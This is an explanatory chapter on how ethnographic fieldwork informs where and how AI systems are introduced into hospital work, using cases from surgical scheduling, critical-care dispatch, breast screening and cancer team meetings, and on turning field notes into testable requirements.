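The surgeons and sponsors who took part in the design had left out at least four decision points in the clerks' day. Clerks read each surgical request for hints that the patient wasn't ready. They allowed for the habits of individual surgeons, some of whom overbooked while others finished early. If they had to move an operation, they considered what the patient had arranged, such as childcare or a long journey. They also renegotiated the schedule when an emergency arrived, equipment failed or no anaesthetist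 was free.

The system's rule for cancelled patients shows how the official version went wrong. The hospital is a major trauma centre, so emergencies regularly displace planned operations, and the developers gave priority to patients labelled "Previously Cancelled". But the label covered only cancellations on the day of surgery, so it missed patients who lost their place the night before or the week before. A clerk remembered one of them: "He chartered a plane to come in and got canceled."

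The training data had a similar problem. The system was to learn durations from the codes surgeons had entered for past operations, but some surgeons picked a code because it got them the equipment they wanted, even though operations under that code were usually shorter than theirs. According to a clerk, one surgeon always put down 2.5 hours and always needed at least 3.5 or 4. If one in five operations under a 2.5-hour code takes four hours and the rest take 2.5, the average is 2.8 hours. A model given only the code would then allow 18 minutes too many for the ordinary operations and 72 minutes too few for the long ones. Some specialties also left preparation or anaesthesia out of the recorded time.

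Better data could fix part of this. A model given the surgeon's name could learn that she overruns, and the hospital could start recording earlier cancellations. But a nurse manager asked the designers whether a patient who had waited almost a year should go before one with cancer, and data can't settle that. Administrators ranked patients by waiting time, clinicians ranked them by urgency, and the clerks had been negotiating compromises between the two groups out of sight.

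Bhardwaj and Faraj call the result "epistemic foreclosure", meaning that early design choices exclude some kinds of knowledge before anyone has weighed them. That seems right about the clerks, but the project did some good on priorities by bringing a hidden conflict into a meeting, where people could have settled it openly. Bhardwaj and Faraj didn't measure the schedules the system produced, so their study shows a mismatch in the design but not how many patients it affected.

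### Three decisions at the dispatch desk

Wilson and colleagues instead studied the work as it was practised, before anyone had built a model, and asked whether there should be one. The desk they studied sends out teams by helicopter or fast car from four bases across Wales to give patients intensive-care treatment. An allocator and a clinician staff the desk in 12-hour shifts, and the clinician also works in the field teams. The Welsh ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and responds to them through its own dispatchers. The desk looks for the few patients who also need a critical care team, and sends one to about 15 incidents a day.

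Each call appears as one line on a shared list. The staff first decide whether to open it, which takes a mouse click and brings up the call-taker's notes. They then decide whether to seek information from the scene. They can listen to the call while it is still going on, type questions for the call-taker to ask, or contact an ambulance crew that has arrived. Finally, the clinician decides whether to send a team, and in rare cases sends one based on the notes alone.

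| | Open the call | Question the scene | Send a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Either member of staff | Either member of staff | The clinician |
| Information | Time, place, rough age, a code, a few words | The call-taker's running notes | Live speech, sometimes video; weather; where the teams are |
| Cases a day | Nearly 2,000 | Over 1,000 | Fewer than 40 |
| Time | A glance | A quick read | A conversation with the scene |
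| Only in people's heads | Which dismissed calls to look at again | What the crew nearby can do | When a busy team will be free, which hospital is short of capacity |
| Who must be told | The colleague at the desk | The call-taker or crew | The field team, the receiving hospital |
| Cost of a needless yes | Seconds | Minutes away from other calls | A team that can't go elsewhere |
| Cost of a wrong no | No critical care | No critical care | No critical care |

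Staff open more than half of the calls, or at least one new call every minute and a half, day and night. They also go back to calls that have changed. The list holds about 100 calls at quiet times and 250 at busy times, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. Calls move in the list as call-takers update them, so anyone who looks away to speak to a field team has to find their place again. Regional ambulance dispatchers use the same software without this problem because each sees only a small part of Wales.

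The line of text can also mislead. Call-takers choose one of 36 question scripts, and the answers produce a code for the type and severity of the incident. If a caller says someone has fallen and is lying under something heavy, the call-taker may pick the script for falls. Its questions establish the height of the fall, which may be small, and the code doesn't reflect the crushing, which may be more dangerous. The free text might mention the crushing, but call-takers have no clinical training and abbreviate in different ways.

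### Why the earlier flags failed

Managers had already tried to help the desk choose which calls to open by adding a function that let call-takers flag calls that might interest it. Call-takers found these calls hard to recognise, and they flagged many unsuitable ones and missed many suitable ones. The flags gave desk staff more to check, with no benefit they could see, and the function was eventually withdrawn.

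Some arithmetic suggests that missed patients did more damage than false flags. Suppose call-takers had recognised all 15 patients and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other calls. They would still have made about 99 false flags, more than six for each correct one. The staff already open over 1,000 calls a day to find those 15 patients, and would gladly have opened 114 instead. But they could have done that only if they trusted the flags to include every patient. Once they knew that the flags missed patients, they had to keep reading the whole list, so every flag was extra work.

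A score from a model would appear at the same step and face the same test. Unlike the flags, it would add nothing to the call-takers' work, and it could draw on the judgement of critical care clinicians instead of people without clinical training.

### Why they chose the step with the least data

Wilson and colleagues chose the decision to open a call as the place for AI, and proposed a simple score that would appear within the existing list. The decision to send a team was the more obvious choice, because by then staff have usually spoken to somebody at the scene and a model could use much more information than a line of text.

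Their main reason is that a computer can't necessarily get rich information. When staff send a team, this information consists of speech, sometimes video, and weather and location data in separate systems. The rest, such as which team began its shift with an equipment problem, is in people's heads or on paper. Official records often differ from a crew's actual skills and equipment. For a model to use any of this, staff would have to type in each change, which would take their attention from patients. By contrast, the call list already holds every call in one format, and its supplier provides a way to add content to a web version.

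Checking the output would also be harder later on. A clinician who receives a suggestion to send a team will want to know what it was based on. A colleague can explain in a few words, but staff expected software's explanations to be long-winded and awkward to question, which may no longer be true of newer systems. They were also horrified at the idea of software scrolling their screen while they were reading. Clinicians also learn much of what they know by asking questions. For example, if a call is about a choking child and a baby is crying in the background, the clinician asks whether that baby is the patient.

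False alarms take up more staff time at each successive step. Suppose that a needless suggestion takes 20 seconds to dismiss when staff are deciding which calls to open, and four minutes when it leads them to question the scene. Fifty a day would take about 17 minutes in the first case and more than three hours in the second. Feedback also takes less time to collect at the start. Each shift, staff could review a few calls that they and the software disagreed about opening, but a similar review of decisions to question the scene would probably take too long.

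In the end, the staff's strong preference for help at the beginning settled the matter. That is a good reason to start there, since people tend not to use a tool they didn't want, but it is weaker evidence that the score will help patients. As a warning, Wilson and colleagues cite a 2021 randomised trial by Blomberg and colleagues, in which a model meant to help emergency dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest was impressively accurate but did not improve their decisions.

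Radiologists treated a mammogram without prompts as reassuring, and desk staff might likewise be reassured by a low score and leave the call unopened. Using the score at the step where staff choose which calls to open makes this risk worse, because they would have read only one line about an unopened call. A wrong decision not to send a team at least follows a conversation that someone can review. An ambulance still goes to the patient, and staff may notice the call again if the call-taker updates it, but a trial of the score would need to count the calls that staff stopped opening.

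Other researchers have also shifted AI support from the final decision to the steps that lead to it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tests such a system with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. It follows earlier proposals to help clinicians form hypotheses and gather data instead of automating the decision.

Choosing where AI enters the work doesn't settle how a person and a machine should work together there. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) describes this with eight features, including the control relations between the two, the timing of their contributions and how much of their information overlaps. Overlap mattered a great deal to the dispatch staff, who wanted to have seen the information behind any suggestion to send a team. They would have seen the information behind a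 score on the call list, because the line is in front of them.

### Which calls should staff have opened?

To train the score, developers need example calls paired with the right answers, called labels. The records could supply a label because they show which calls led to a team giving critical care. On an average day, though, that label covers at most 15 calls, and a model can learn very little from it about the other 1,985.

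It is also wrong for some of the 15. If a patient dies before the team can do anything, the record contains no critical care intervention, though sending the team may have been a good decision. The same is true if the team accompanies a patient who needs close watching but turns out not to need treatment on the way to hospital. If the desk sent nobody, the records seldom show whether a team would have helped. Hospital notes can reveal some of these patients, but collecting enough notes would be difficult and expensive.

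Even perfect records wouldn't solve the problem, because whether staff should open a call depends on what else is on the list. They should open a borderline call on a quiet morning, when they have time to spare, but opening the identical call in a busy hour could mean missing a worse one. Two copies of the same line would then need opposite labels. We also can't judge the choice by what staff found, because they open many calls expecting to rule them out, and ruling a call out quickly is a success.

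Wilson and colleagues think the score can be at most a relative weight, an estimate of how much it is worth opening a call when the rest of the list is average. They regard the desk's own clinicians as the best source for it. A model that learns from the clinicians will share their blind spots, so it can't show them which kinds of patient they habitually miss. But it can apply their judgement to every line at any time, including when both of them are busy with field teams and nobody is watching the list, sometimes for half an hour or more.

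### The same questions for mammograms and team meetings

In breast screening, AI could sort the images before anyone reads them, mark them during the reading, or replace one reader. In an MDT meeting, it could prepare the cases, contribute to the discussion or draft the record. The table answers the seven questions for each of these points, with cases and time combined.

| Point | Who decides | Information then | Cases and time | Only in people's heads | Who must be told | Cost of a mistake |
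|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a reading | The programme, by a fixed rule | Images | Everyone screened; nobody is waiting | Little | The readers | A cancer gets one reader instead of two |
| During a reading | The radiologist | Images, the form, earlier films | Everyone screened; a short reading | Why a feature looks harmless | The next reader | False reassurance or a needless recall |
| In place of a reader | The remaining reader | Images, one reader's notes | Everyone screened; saves a whole reading | What the absent reader would have noticed | Whoever settles disagreements | No second person to catch a miss |
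| MDT preparation | Each specialist alone | Scans, slides and reports, often incomplete | Hours per meeting | Whom to ask for what is missing | The original reporter, if the diagnosis changes | The meeting may catch it |
| MDT discussion | The clinician, with the team | Everything people show or say | About four minutes a patient | The patient's home life and wishes | Everyone present | The wrong treatment |
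| MDT record | The clinician | The decision just made | Part of the same four minutes | How sure the team was | Staff who treat the patient later | Colleagues follow the wrong plan |

Using AI to sort images before radiologists read them has the best evidence behind it. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software scored the mammograms of about half of them from 1 to 10, while the other half had standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI group had a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected.

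The main question was whether the change led to more missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds after a clear result, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but even the upper end of the estimated range was an 18% increase, just within the trial's preset limit of 20%. The radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's marks as they read the mammograms, so the trial tested two entry points at once and can't show how much each contributed.

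*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a new trial at 30 sites in England that tests software as a substitute for the second reader. The trial will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The prototype that British radiologists tried two decades ago was meant to replace the first reader, whose notes saved the second one work. Replacing the second reader keeps those notes but leaves no colleague to read them. If the radiologist and the software disagree, whoever settles the case will have the radiologist's reasons but probably much less explanation from the software. Fieldworkers at the trial sites could start by observing those cases.

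The answers in the table suggest that preparation is the best point to introduce AI into the work of MDT meetings. Specialists have hours for it instead of minutes, and others can catch mistakes in the meeting. The main difficulty is missing material, since nearly half of the images in the Dublin meetings came from other hospitals. Drafting the record is a reasonable second choice if the team corrects the draft on the shared screen before moving to the next patient. The discussion itself comes last, because much of what decides a difficult case is something a nurse or clinician says aloud.

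This only seems to contradict Procter and colleagues, who consider the MDT meeting arguably the most significant site for an AI system's accountability, because all the evidence on a patient comes together there. The dispatch study is a reason to be careful with that argument, since the decision to send a team also brought everything together and was the hardest to support. But Procter and colleagues are concerned with where people will ask for a system's output to be justified, and that will be the meeting even if the output came from the preparation. A developer who builds for the preparation still has to provide something that the radiologist can explain to the whole team.

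### When the answer is not to build

Some points on the map should stay without AI, and answering the seven questions usually shows why. Sometimes people need something other than a prediction, like the British radiologist who spent ten minutes trying to reach a doctor by phone and needed a working phone number. In other cases, the people involved disagree about the goal, as they did over long waits and cancer in the Canadian hospital. A model would have to adopt one side's answer, and that choice would look like a calculation.

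A third is that nobody could find out whether the system was wrong. The dispatch team came close to this with its labels, and avoided it only because staff had time to review a few calls on each shift. Where such a review would take too much time and the hospital never learns the outcomes, it can't tell whether a system it has installed is helpful or harmful.

Ordinary software may also do the job. The dispatch staff lose their place partly because their list was designed for regional teams. A view that kept a user's position, or marked the calls nobody had opened, would help and would need no training data. The obstacle is that the wider ambulance service owns the list and sets the pace and budget for changes. Adding a model's score would also need the service's approval, so a fair comparison would test the simpler change alongside it.

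## Turning field notes into requirements

Where the map shows a place worth building for, someone has to write down what the system must do there. A programmer can't build anything from field notes that record a radiologist's passing remark about the edge of a film, and most radiologists would struggle to recognise their own work in a software specification. Seven links connect the field notes to the specification. A team that writes down only the last few will have trouble finding out later why a requirement exists, or whether it still makes sense.

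### From a remark to a requirement

The table takes the British radiologist's remark, that the software often marked artefacts along the edge of the film, through the chain.

| Link | The prompt at the edge of the film |
|---|---|
| Field extract | The radiologist's words, with the date, the image and who was present |
| What the person was accomplishing | Setting a mark aside for a reason that another radiologist would accept |
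| What AI would disturb or could support | Each mark adds something to explain; a record of past marks could be more reliable than memory |
| Need | To know, while dealing with a mark, how often marks like it have been right |
| Requirement | When a reader selects a prompt, the display gives the screening centre's record for that feature type and image region |
| Test | A tester selects prompts in several regions and compares the display with the centre's audit |
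| Who is responsible | The manufacturer for the display, the centre's audit lead for the record behind it |

Working out what the person was accomplishing takes the most judgement, because the same remark can support different answers. The researchers had asked the trial's readers to think aloud, so this radiologist may have given a reason only because somebody was listening. In that case the radiologist may have wanted only fewer useless marks, and the requirement would be for the software to stop marking artefacts. But in other notes, several readers explained prompts by what the software usually did, and radiologists in ordinary screening wrote reasons for each other on the form, so giving reasons was part of the job even without a researcher present.

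A statement of need should not name a technology, so that other solutions stay open. For example, "The reader needs a heat map" specifies a design, while "The reader needs to know how often marks like this one have been right" could be met by a display, a printed sheet beside the viewer or a monthly meeting about false marks.

Some teams start with general principles instead of field notes. *A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Moreno-Sánchez, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) uses the seven principles of a European Commission expert group, such as human oversight and accountability. For each group of people involved, it derives requirements that apply to any disease and specifies what to measure. These requirements cover risks that people in a reading room are unlikely to mention, such as an attack that poisons the training data. But nobody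 could infer from the principles that radiologists judge a mark partly by where it lies, so a project probably needs both principles and fieldwork.

### The edge of the film in numbers

Suppose a screening centre has followed up 1,000 prompts and knows which of them marked a cancer. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Position of the prompt | Prompts | Marked a cancer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
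| Near the edge | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Elsewhere | 800 | 39 | 4.9% |
| Whole image | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |

The overall rate of 4.0% is eight times the rate near the edge and somewhat below the rate elsewhere. A reader who knew only the overall rate would take edge prompts too seriously and the others not quite seriously enough.

A rate based on one cancer in 200 is also unreliable. If one more edge prompt had marked a cancer, the rate would have doubled. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from roughly 0.01% to 2.8%. At 2.8%, 200 prompts would include five or six cancers on average, and the centre would find one or none only about one time in 40. At 0.01%, it would be about as unlikely to find any.

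For the other 800 prompts, the interval is about 3.5% to 6.6%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the centre can be fairly confident that edge prompts are right less often. It can't tell whether they are right half as often or hardly ever.

Different users need different things from these figures. A reader who selects a prompt needs plain counts with the dates they cover, such as "1 of 200 prompts near the edge marked a cancer; elsewhere, 39 of 800", because "0.5%" looks more precise than one cancer in 200 prompts justifies. The audit lead also needs the intervals and a count of the cancers the software missed in each region, which a record of prompts doesn't include. The manufacturer needs the 199 edge images on which the software marked something harmless, to try to fix the fault.

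The screening director needs to know that the figures don't justify hiding all edge prompts. Hiding them would spare readers 200 marks and appear to remove the mark from one cancer. If the true cancer rate among those marks were 2.8%, it would remove the marks from five or six.

The display might do similar harm by encouraging readers to dismiss edge prompts too readily. Comparing the screen with the audit wouldn't reveal this. A better test would have readers assess a set of images that includes some cancers near the edge, with and without the counts, and check whether they miss more of those cancers when the counts are shown.

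Procter and colleagues suggest breaking accuracy down by feature type as well as region, which leaves fewer prompts in each group. If the 200 edge prompts were split equally among three types, each would have about 67. Even if none of the 67 marked a cancer, the true rate could be as high as 5.4%, which is above the rate for the rest of the image. Pooling several centres' records would help, but if the edge marks come from one centre's equipment, pooling would hide the pattern its radiologists had noticed. The centre could start with regions alone and add feature types when it has enough cases.

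The results also arrive late. If readers dismiss a prompt and don't recall the woman, the centre may not learn that the prompt was right until she develops symptoms or comes back for her next screening. Recent counts therefore make the software look worse than it is, so the display should use only cases old enough for the outcome to be known. After a software update the old counts no longer apply, but the centre can run the new version on stored images whose outcomes it knows.

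With these points added, the requirement reads: *When a screening reader selects a prompt, the display shows how many earlier prompts in that image region the centre has followed up, and how many of those marked a confirmed cancer. It also shows the same two numbers for the rest of the image, the dates covered and the software version.* The requirement is long, but a tester can check every part of it.

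### Explanations to choose from

A track record helps a reader judge how much weight to give a prompt, but it doesn't explain why the software marked a particular spot. Procter and colleagues treat a prompt without reasons as incomplete. The screening form paired "suspicious" with the reasons for suspicion, while the software supplied only the equivalent of "suspicious".

Developers have several ways to supply the other half. For a marked cluster of calcium flecks, they might look like this:

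| Kind of local explanation | What the reader sees | What the reader still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The areas that most affected the output | Why those areas matter |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would alter the output, such as fewer flecks | Whether that difference matters medically |
| Named features | Terms such as size, shape and distribution | Whether the software measured them correctly |
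| Similar cases | Earlier images with their diagnoses | Whether they are alike in the way that counts |

Procter and colleagues decline to rank the techniques, because the choice depends on the application and the setting. They propose letting users open several in turn, so that the explanation becomes richer as they ask for more. Explanations for images should also use the features that radiologists use and account for how breast tissue appears on an X-ray. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues cite work in which medical experts strongly preferred interactive explanations to fixed ones.

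However, choosing takes time, and a screening reader has little. One short reason in the form's vocabulary would be a sensible default, with the rest available on request. The test should include wrong prompts. If readers accept more of them with the explanation than without it, the requirement has failed, even if readers liked the explanation.

### A searchable record of the system

The counts for edge prompts need a source. Readers in the trial relied on memory, but Procter and colleagues propose a shared system biography, a record built up case by case of the system's outputs, how staff responded and what proved true. Procter's team took part of the idea from a study by Carrie Cai and her co-authors, who noticed pathologists looking online for images like the one they were examining and built a tool that searches diagnosed cases for similar images.

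An entry in the biography might include the image, the software version, its output, any explanation the reader opened, the reader's decision and reason, and the eventual diagnosis. Staff could search the entries by any characteristics they chose. A radiologist assessing a mark in a dense breast, for instance, could look up earlier marks of that kind and see how many were cancers and how colleagues had responded. If the search found nothing similar, the software might not have handled such a case before, and its output might be less reliable. New staff could use the biography to learn how the software tends to behave, and auditors could use it to trace a decision.

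Procter and colleagues left building and testing a biography to future work. One foreseeable problem is that a search may find no similar cases more because it was too specific than because the case is unusual. Almost any patient looks unique if staff specify enough characteristics. To decide whether a case is unusual, the system should therefore run one standard search that staff can't narrow.

Filling in the record also takes time. The software in the trial produced about 2,000 prompts for every 1,000 women, so spending five seconds on each would add nearly three hours of work. A reasonable requirement is that the system log outputs and decisions automatically, and ask for a reason only when the reader's final decision goes against the software.

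Procter and colleagues want the biography to help the reader with the case in hand and also to serve as a formal record for audit. The clinic files Garfinkel studied worked for colleagues but not for outsiders who wanted to count cases. Radiologists are likely to write less, or to write what looks best, if they know that managers will read their reasons for overruling the software. Procter and colleagues expect hospitals to need rules for adding to the record and maintaining it. Those rules should cover who may use it to judge individual staff.

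### Noticing when performance changes

A good record can become out of date without anyone noticing. In data drift, the cases change, for example because the hospital has bought a new X-ray machine. In concept drift, the relation between the image and the right answer changes, for example if pathologists redefine what counts as a cancer. Procter and colleagues point out that radiologists in the NHS breast screening programme are already regularly monitored and audited, and propose using the biography to do the same for AI systems.

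Confirmed cancers are too rare to give a quick warning of a decline. Suppose 4.9% of prompts away from the edge mark a cancer when the software is working normally, as in the invented figures. In a batch of 100 such prompts, the centre would expect about five cancers but find two or fewer about one time in eight. An alarm set to go off at two or fewer would therefore sound repeatedly when nothing was wrong. A threshold low enough to avoid this would be slow to detect a real decline.

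The number of prompts per image and the share of images with no prompt are available on the same day, because they don't depend on a diagnosis. A sudden change in either is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the software has got worse. The requirement could combine a weekly check of these figures with a slower check against diagnoses. It should also name who receives the warning and who can switch the software off, because otherwise the warning may go unread.

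### Recording what experts take for granted

Staff never mention some needs because everyone in the room already knows them. Procter and colleagues want an observer to take the time to record some of this shared knowledge. They suggest that staff could also agree on examples of good practice and then examine what these look like in actual work.

The French radiologists had to overrule a mammography tool that kept scoring surgical scars as likely cancers. Any radiologist would take a scar into account without comment, but the software requirement has to spell out that when the patient's record shows an operation at the site of a mark, the display must mention the operation beside the mark. The test would use images of women who had had surgery, including some whose cancer had returned at the scar. Otherwise a system that ignored scars would pass.

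The hospital should expect to add to this list after the software arrives, because fieldworkers mostly discover an unspoken assumption when something breaks it, as the French tool did. A clinician also needs to agree that each assumption is correct, since long-standing habits can contain unnoticed mistakes as well as skill.

### A requirement from the team meeting

In the second example, from the breast cancer meetings, the clinician corrected the pathology findings on the record form as the team talked. The team thus settled the facts and the decision together, in front of everyone who might object, and left a record that other staff could follow.

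A prediction of the patient's outlook would usually use data entered before the meeting. If the pathologist then corrected the tumour's grade, the form would show the new grade while the screen still showed a prediction based on the old one. The team could easily base its decision on that outdated prediction. But software can recalculate immediately, so the team could see whether the correction changed the prediction.

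The team therefore needs to know which findings a prediction depends on, and to be able to correct those findings together before deciding. To turn this into a requirement for an MDT meeting, it helps to ask where the prediction appears, at what point in the discussion, and beside what. These questions draw on what Procter and colleagues call the grammar of accounts, meaning the expected place, time and combination of things.

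1. The prediction appears on the shared screen after the radiologist and pathologist have reported, when the clinician asks for it.
2. It appears beside the findings that the system used, each with its source and date.
3. When someone corrects a finding, the system recalculates in view of the team and shows the earlier result next to the new one.
4. The clinician records the final prediction, and the team's reason for following or rejecting it, before the next patient.

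These are better written as separate requirements, because a system could meet some and fail others. The hospital can test them in a rehearsal with an invented patient and a deliberate mistake in the pathology findings. When the pathologist corrects the mistake, observers check whether the prediction changes. They also ask the nurse in the farthest seat to read aloud the findings the prediction is based on. Later, a clinician who missed the rehearsal reads the record and explains what the team relied on.

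The rehearsal can't show whether the team would make better decisions, since clinicians may refuse to judge an invented patient, as they did in the heart-pump study. Checking this requires real meetings and outcomes.

The manufacturer is responsible for the recalculation, the pathologist for the findings, the clinician for the entry in the record, and the meeting's coordinator for the screen. Someone also has to teach the team what a normal prediction looks like so that they can question an odd one.

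### How drafts go wrong

The most common mistake is probably restating a principle as a requirement. For example, a tester couldn't show that a system fails to meet "The system shall be transparent and explainable to clinicians." Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues note that most guidelines on trustworthy AI are so abstract that developers can't tell how to apply them. Asking which field extract a requirement came from usually reveals the mistake, because a restated principle doesn't come from one.

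Copying a user's request straight into a requirement is a harder mistake to spot, because it looks like listening. Clinicians in the heart-pump study asked which factors had driven a prediction, and many assumed these were causes they could treat. A developer who wrote "the system lists the five most important factors" would have given them what they asked for and reinforced that assumption. A better requirement would have the display warn that changing a listed factor may not change the outcome.

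A team can also write requirements that are tied to today's workflow. The British radiologists read films on a viewer and wrote on a paper form, and a requirement to print each prompt beside the second comment box would have been useless within a few years. Even the word "edge" may not suit digital images, which don't have the same blemishes as film, so the worked requirement refers to image regions, which the centre can redraw from its own audit. Procter and colleagues accept that the move from film and paper changes how staff account for their decisions, but argue that staff still need to do so. To check whether a requirement only describes the current equipment, a team can imagine the same staff with new equipment and see whether the requirement still makes sense.

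### The people behind the display

Each requirement so far depends on work that the software can't do. For the edge counts, somebody has to match every prompt with the eventual diagnosis and decide where the edge region ends. Readers need training in how little they can conclude from a record of 1 in 200. If the audit lead leaves and nobody takes over, the display will keep showing the same counts, which will look as reliable as before.

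Procter and colleagues call the whole arrangement a trust architecture, meaning the technical and human infrastructure that supports and sustains trust in an AI system. The technical side consists of explanation methods, the system biography and the data systems for checking performance. The human side consists of governance procedures, working protocols and new skills, including interpreting the system's explanations and auditing it. The researchers expect these arrangements to take time to develop, to involve professional bodies, regulators and patient groups, and to be shaped by outside standards.

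They also warn that validating and auditing AI may cancel out some of the savings it promises. This work belongs in the business case before a hospital signs a contract, because a plan that counts the time radiologists save but not the time the audit lead spends covers only the technical half of the costs.

Thieme and colleagues, who studied feeding-tube X-rays, argue for building AI into the safeguards that staff already use, such as reviewing information and following guidelines, rather than treating it as a separate thing whose output a person must then verify. For the breast team, this would mean correcting a prediction in the same way, and on the same form, as a pathology figure. This is a good default because people are more likely to keep up a check they already do. It is less suitable for drift, which no existing check on individual patients would pick up.

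### Reusing findings through design patterns

A full field study for every hospital and every tool would cost too much, so Procter and colleagues propose recording recurring situations as design patterns, which are structured descriptions of a situation and what a designer should consider in it. One pattern might describe MDT meetings and another the reading of medical images.

The idea of a pattern comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who catalogued building designs that worked, and programmers later borrowed it for software. Martin and Sommerville adapted it to fieldwork in *Patterns of Cooperative Interaction*. Their patterns are regularities in how people organise work with each other and with the objects they use. Each has a general description and at least two examples from particular studies, so that readers can always go back to the detail. They wanted to help designers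 who weren't familiar with the field and saw a pile of unrelated studies. Sommerville, Martin and Rouncefield pointed out in *Informing the Requirements Process with Patterns of Cooperative Interaction* that researchers had worked on getting findings into a single project but had paid little attention to carrying them over to others.

The collection has ten patterns, among them "Public artefact", "Working with interruptions" and "Artefact as an audit trail". The audit trail pattern comes from two very different workplaces, an air traffic control room and the office of a catering firm. Controllers wrote on paper flight strips, and the caterer's staff added notes and stamps to an invoice as it moved around the office. Anyone working in either place could see from the paper what had happened and what remained to be done. A designer who replaces the paper may remove this shared record without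 noticing.

The breast screening form fits the same pattern, because each reader's comment shows who has looked and what they thought. Someone designing an electronic form could therefore ask whether the second reader will still see the first reader's comment, and in what order.

Patterns follow a template, which works as a checklist for a first visit. It covers the pattern's name, the people and resources involved, how a plan or object represents the work, the layout of the place, how people coordinate, and which groups take part. For the breast team, the layout entry would describe two screens that everyone could see and point to. For one of the heart hospitals, it would describe a 40-seat table with a screen that most people couldn't read. An "MDT meeting" pattern that left out this difference would mislead a designer about who could use a projected prediction.

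The record of this approach is discouraging. In the 2011 handbook entry *Patterns of Cooperative Interaction*, Martin thought the project had worked as an introduction to fieldwork, and his own team had used the patterns to analyse a new setting. But he knew of nobody else who had done so, and nobody outside the team had added to the collection. He suspected that people prefer to start their own collections, and admitted that the material had been forced somewhat to fit the template. Recurring patterns were also harder to find than the team had hoped, because published papers contain only the extracts that suit the author's argument.

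Medical imaging may suit patterns better, since hospitals do similar work under similar professional rules, but Procter and colleagues offer no evidence of this yet. Until someone tests it, a pattern is best used as a list of things to look for, and the requirement should still come from field notes taken at the hospital.

### Should fieldwork produce requirements?

Some ethnographers think it is a mistake to expect requirements from fieldwork. *What Are Workplace Studies For?* (Plowman, Rogers and Ramage, 1995) reviewed studies meant to inform the design of systems for group work, and described a tension between explaining a setting and giving designers something they can use. It warned that turning a detailed account into formal requirements may lose or distort its richness and significance.

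The edge-of-film example shows what they had in mind. The radiologist said that the software had marked "something that I think is artefact". The requirement turns this tentative judgement about one image into a table lookup and omits the "I think". Doubts of this kind spread, and Schmidt noted in *The critical role of workplace studies in CSCW* a growing disillusionment with what such studies contributed to systems for cooperative work.

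The best-known objection is in *Implications for Design* (Dourish, 2006). Ethnographic papers at the main conference on human-computer interaction customarily ended with design recommendations, and reviewers tended to mark down those that didn't. Dourish thought this reduced ethnographers to fact collectors, when the value of a study lies in its analysis, which gives people new ways of thinking about a setting. Dourish also thought it made designers the judges of what research was for and implied that people use technology as its designers intended. In Dourish's view, adapting technology is a normal part of using it, and better design won't eliminate that.

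His example is a study of the Internet in Trinidad by Daniel Miller and Don Slater. So many people had emigrated that families used the Internet to stay in touch and to go on living as Trinidadians. The study undermined the assumption that life online is separate from ordinary life. That finding would affect many designs, even though the study contains no list of features to build.

Dourish objected to judging a study's worth by its recommendations, but he did not reject recommendations altogether. He called the Lancaster work on air traffic control a success in design terms, and observed that the most effective result of a study might be advice on what not to build. *From Workplace to Development*, a survey of workplace studies, defends their practical use more directly, arguing that the studies taken together can support design decisions. Martin and Sommerville accept that patterns simplify,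 but consider this reasonable because design always involves selection, provided that the full description remains available.

Procter and colleagues agree with Dourish in principle. They state that their case studies yield no simple technical implications for design, and that fieldwork is a way of understanding a setting from which recommendations may eventually follow. But they also announce a toolkit of methods for writing user requirements for trustworthy AI. The toolkit is compatible with their position if it helps people do the analysis in their own hospital, and they do plan to develop the system's explanations together with the people who will use them. It would conflict with their position if someone filled in the templates without having watched any work. That is a real danger, because the only people known to have applied patterns to a new setting were experienced fieldworkers.

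Dourish was writing about how to judge research, but a hospital choosing software will sign a contract with or without a field study. If the fieldworkers decline to write requirements, somebody who knows less about the work will write them. In the Canadian scheduling project, the surgeons and sponsors wrote them and left out most of what the clerks did. Dourish's objection still applies to how the hospital uses the requirements. Fieldworkers have to interpret what someone said to infer what that person was accomplishing, and another fieldworker might interpret it differently.

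For this reason, the extract and the fieldworker's reasoning should stay attached to the requirement. When a supplier proposes a cheaper display, the hospital can then reread the radiologist's words, including the "I think", and ask whether that display would have helped. Sometimes the hospital will decide to drop the requirement.

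## Matching the requirements to law, standards and guidelines

Before a hospital drops a requirement, someone should check whether it is needed to comply with a law or device standard. This takes some interpretation, because official texts on medical AI mostly set goals, such as transparency, and leave manufacturers to decide what a radiologist should see on the screen. Field notes can supply much of this detail.

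### The seven European requirements

The European Commission's expert group on AI published seven voluntary requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. The table summarises how Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues explain each one for healthcare and adds a question that the requirement leaves open for people who know the work to answer.

| Requirement | What it means in healthcare | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
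| Human agency and oversight | Clinicians can make informed choices and intervene | Whether they form an opinion before they see the output |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, resists attacks and has a fallback | Which mistakes staff are able to catch |
| Privacy and data governance | Patient data are secure, with controlled access | Who may read the reasons that staff record |
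| Transparency | Clinicians get explanations, and patients know that AI is involved | What a reader needs to know at a given moment |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No group gets worse results for reasons unrelated to the illness | Which patients the system misjudges, such as women with surgical scars |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | The system benefits society and limits environmental harm | Whether junior staff still see enough abnormal cases to learn from |
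| Accountability | People can audit the system, manage its risks and put errors right | Who has to justify a decision, and to whom |

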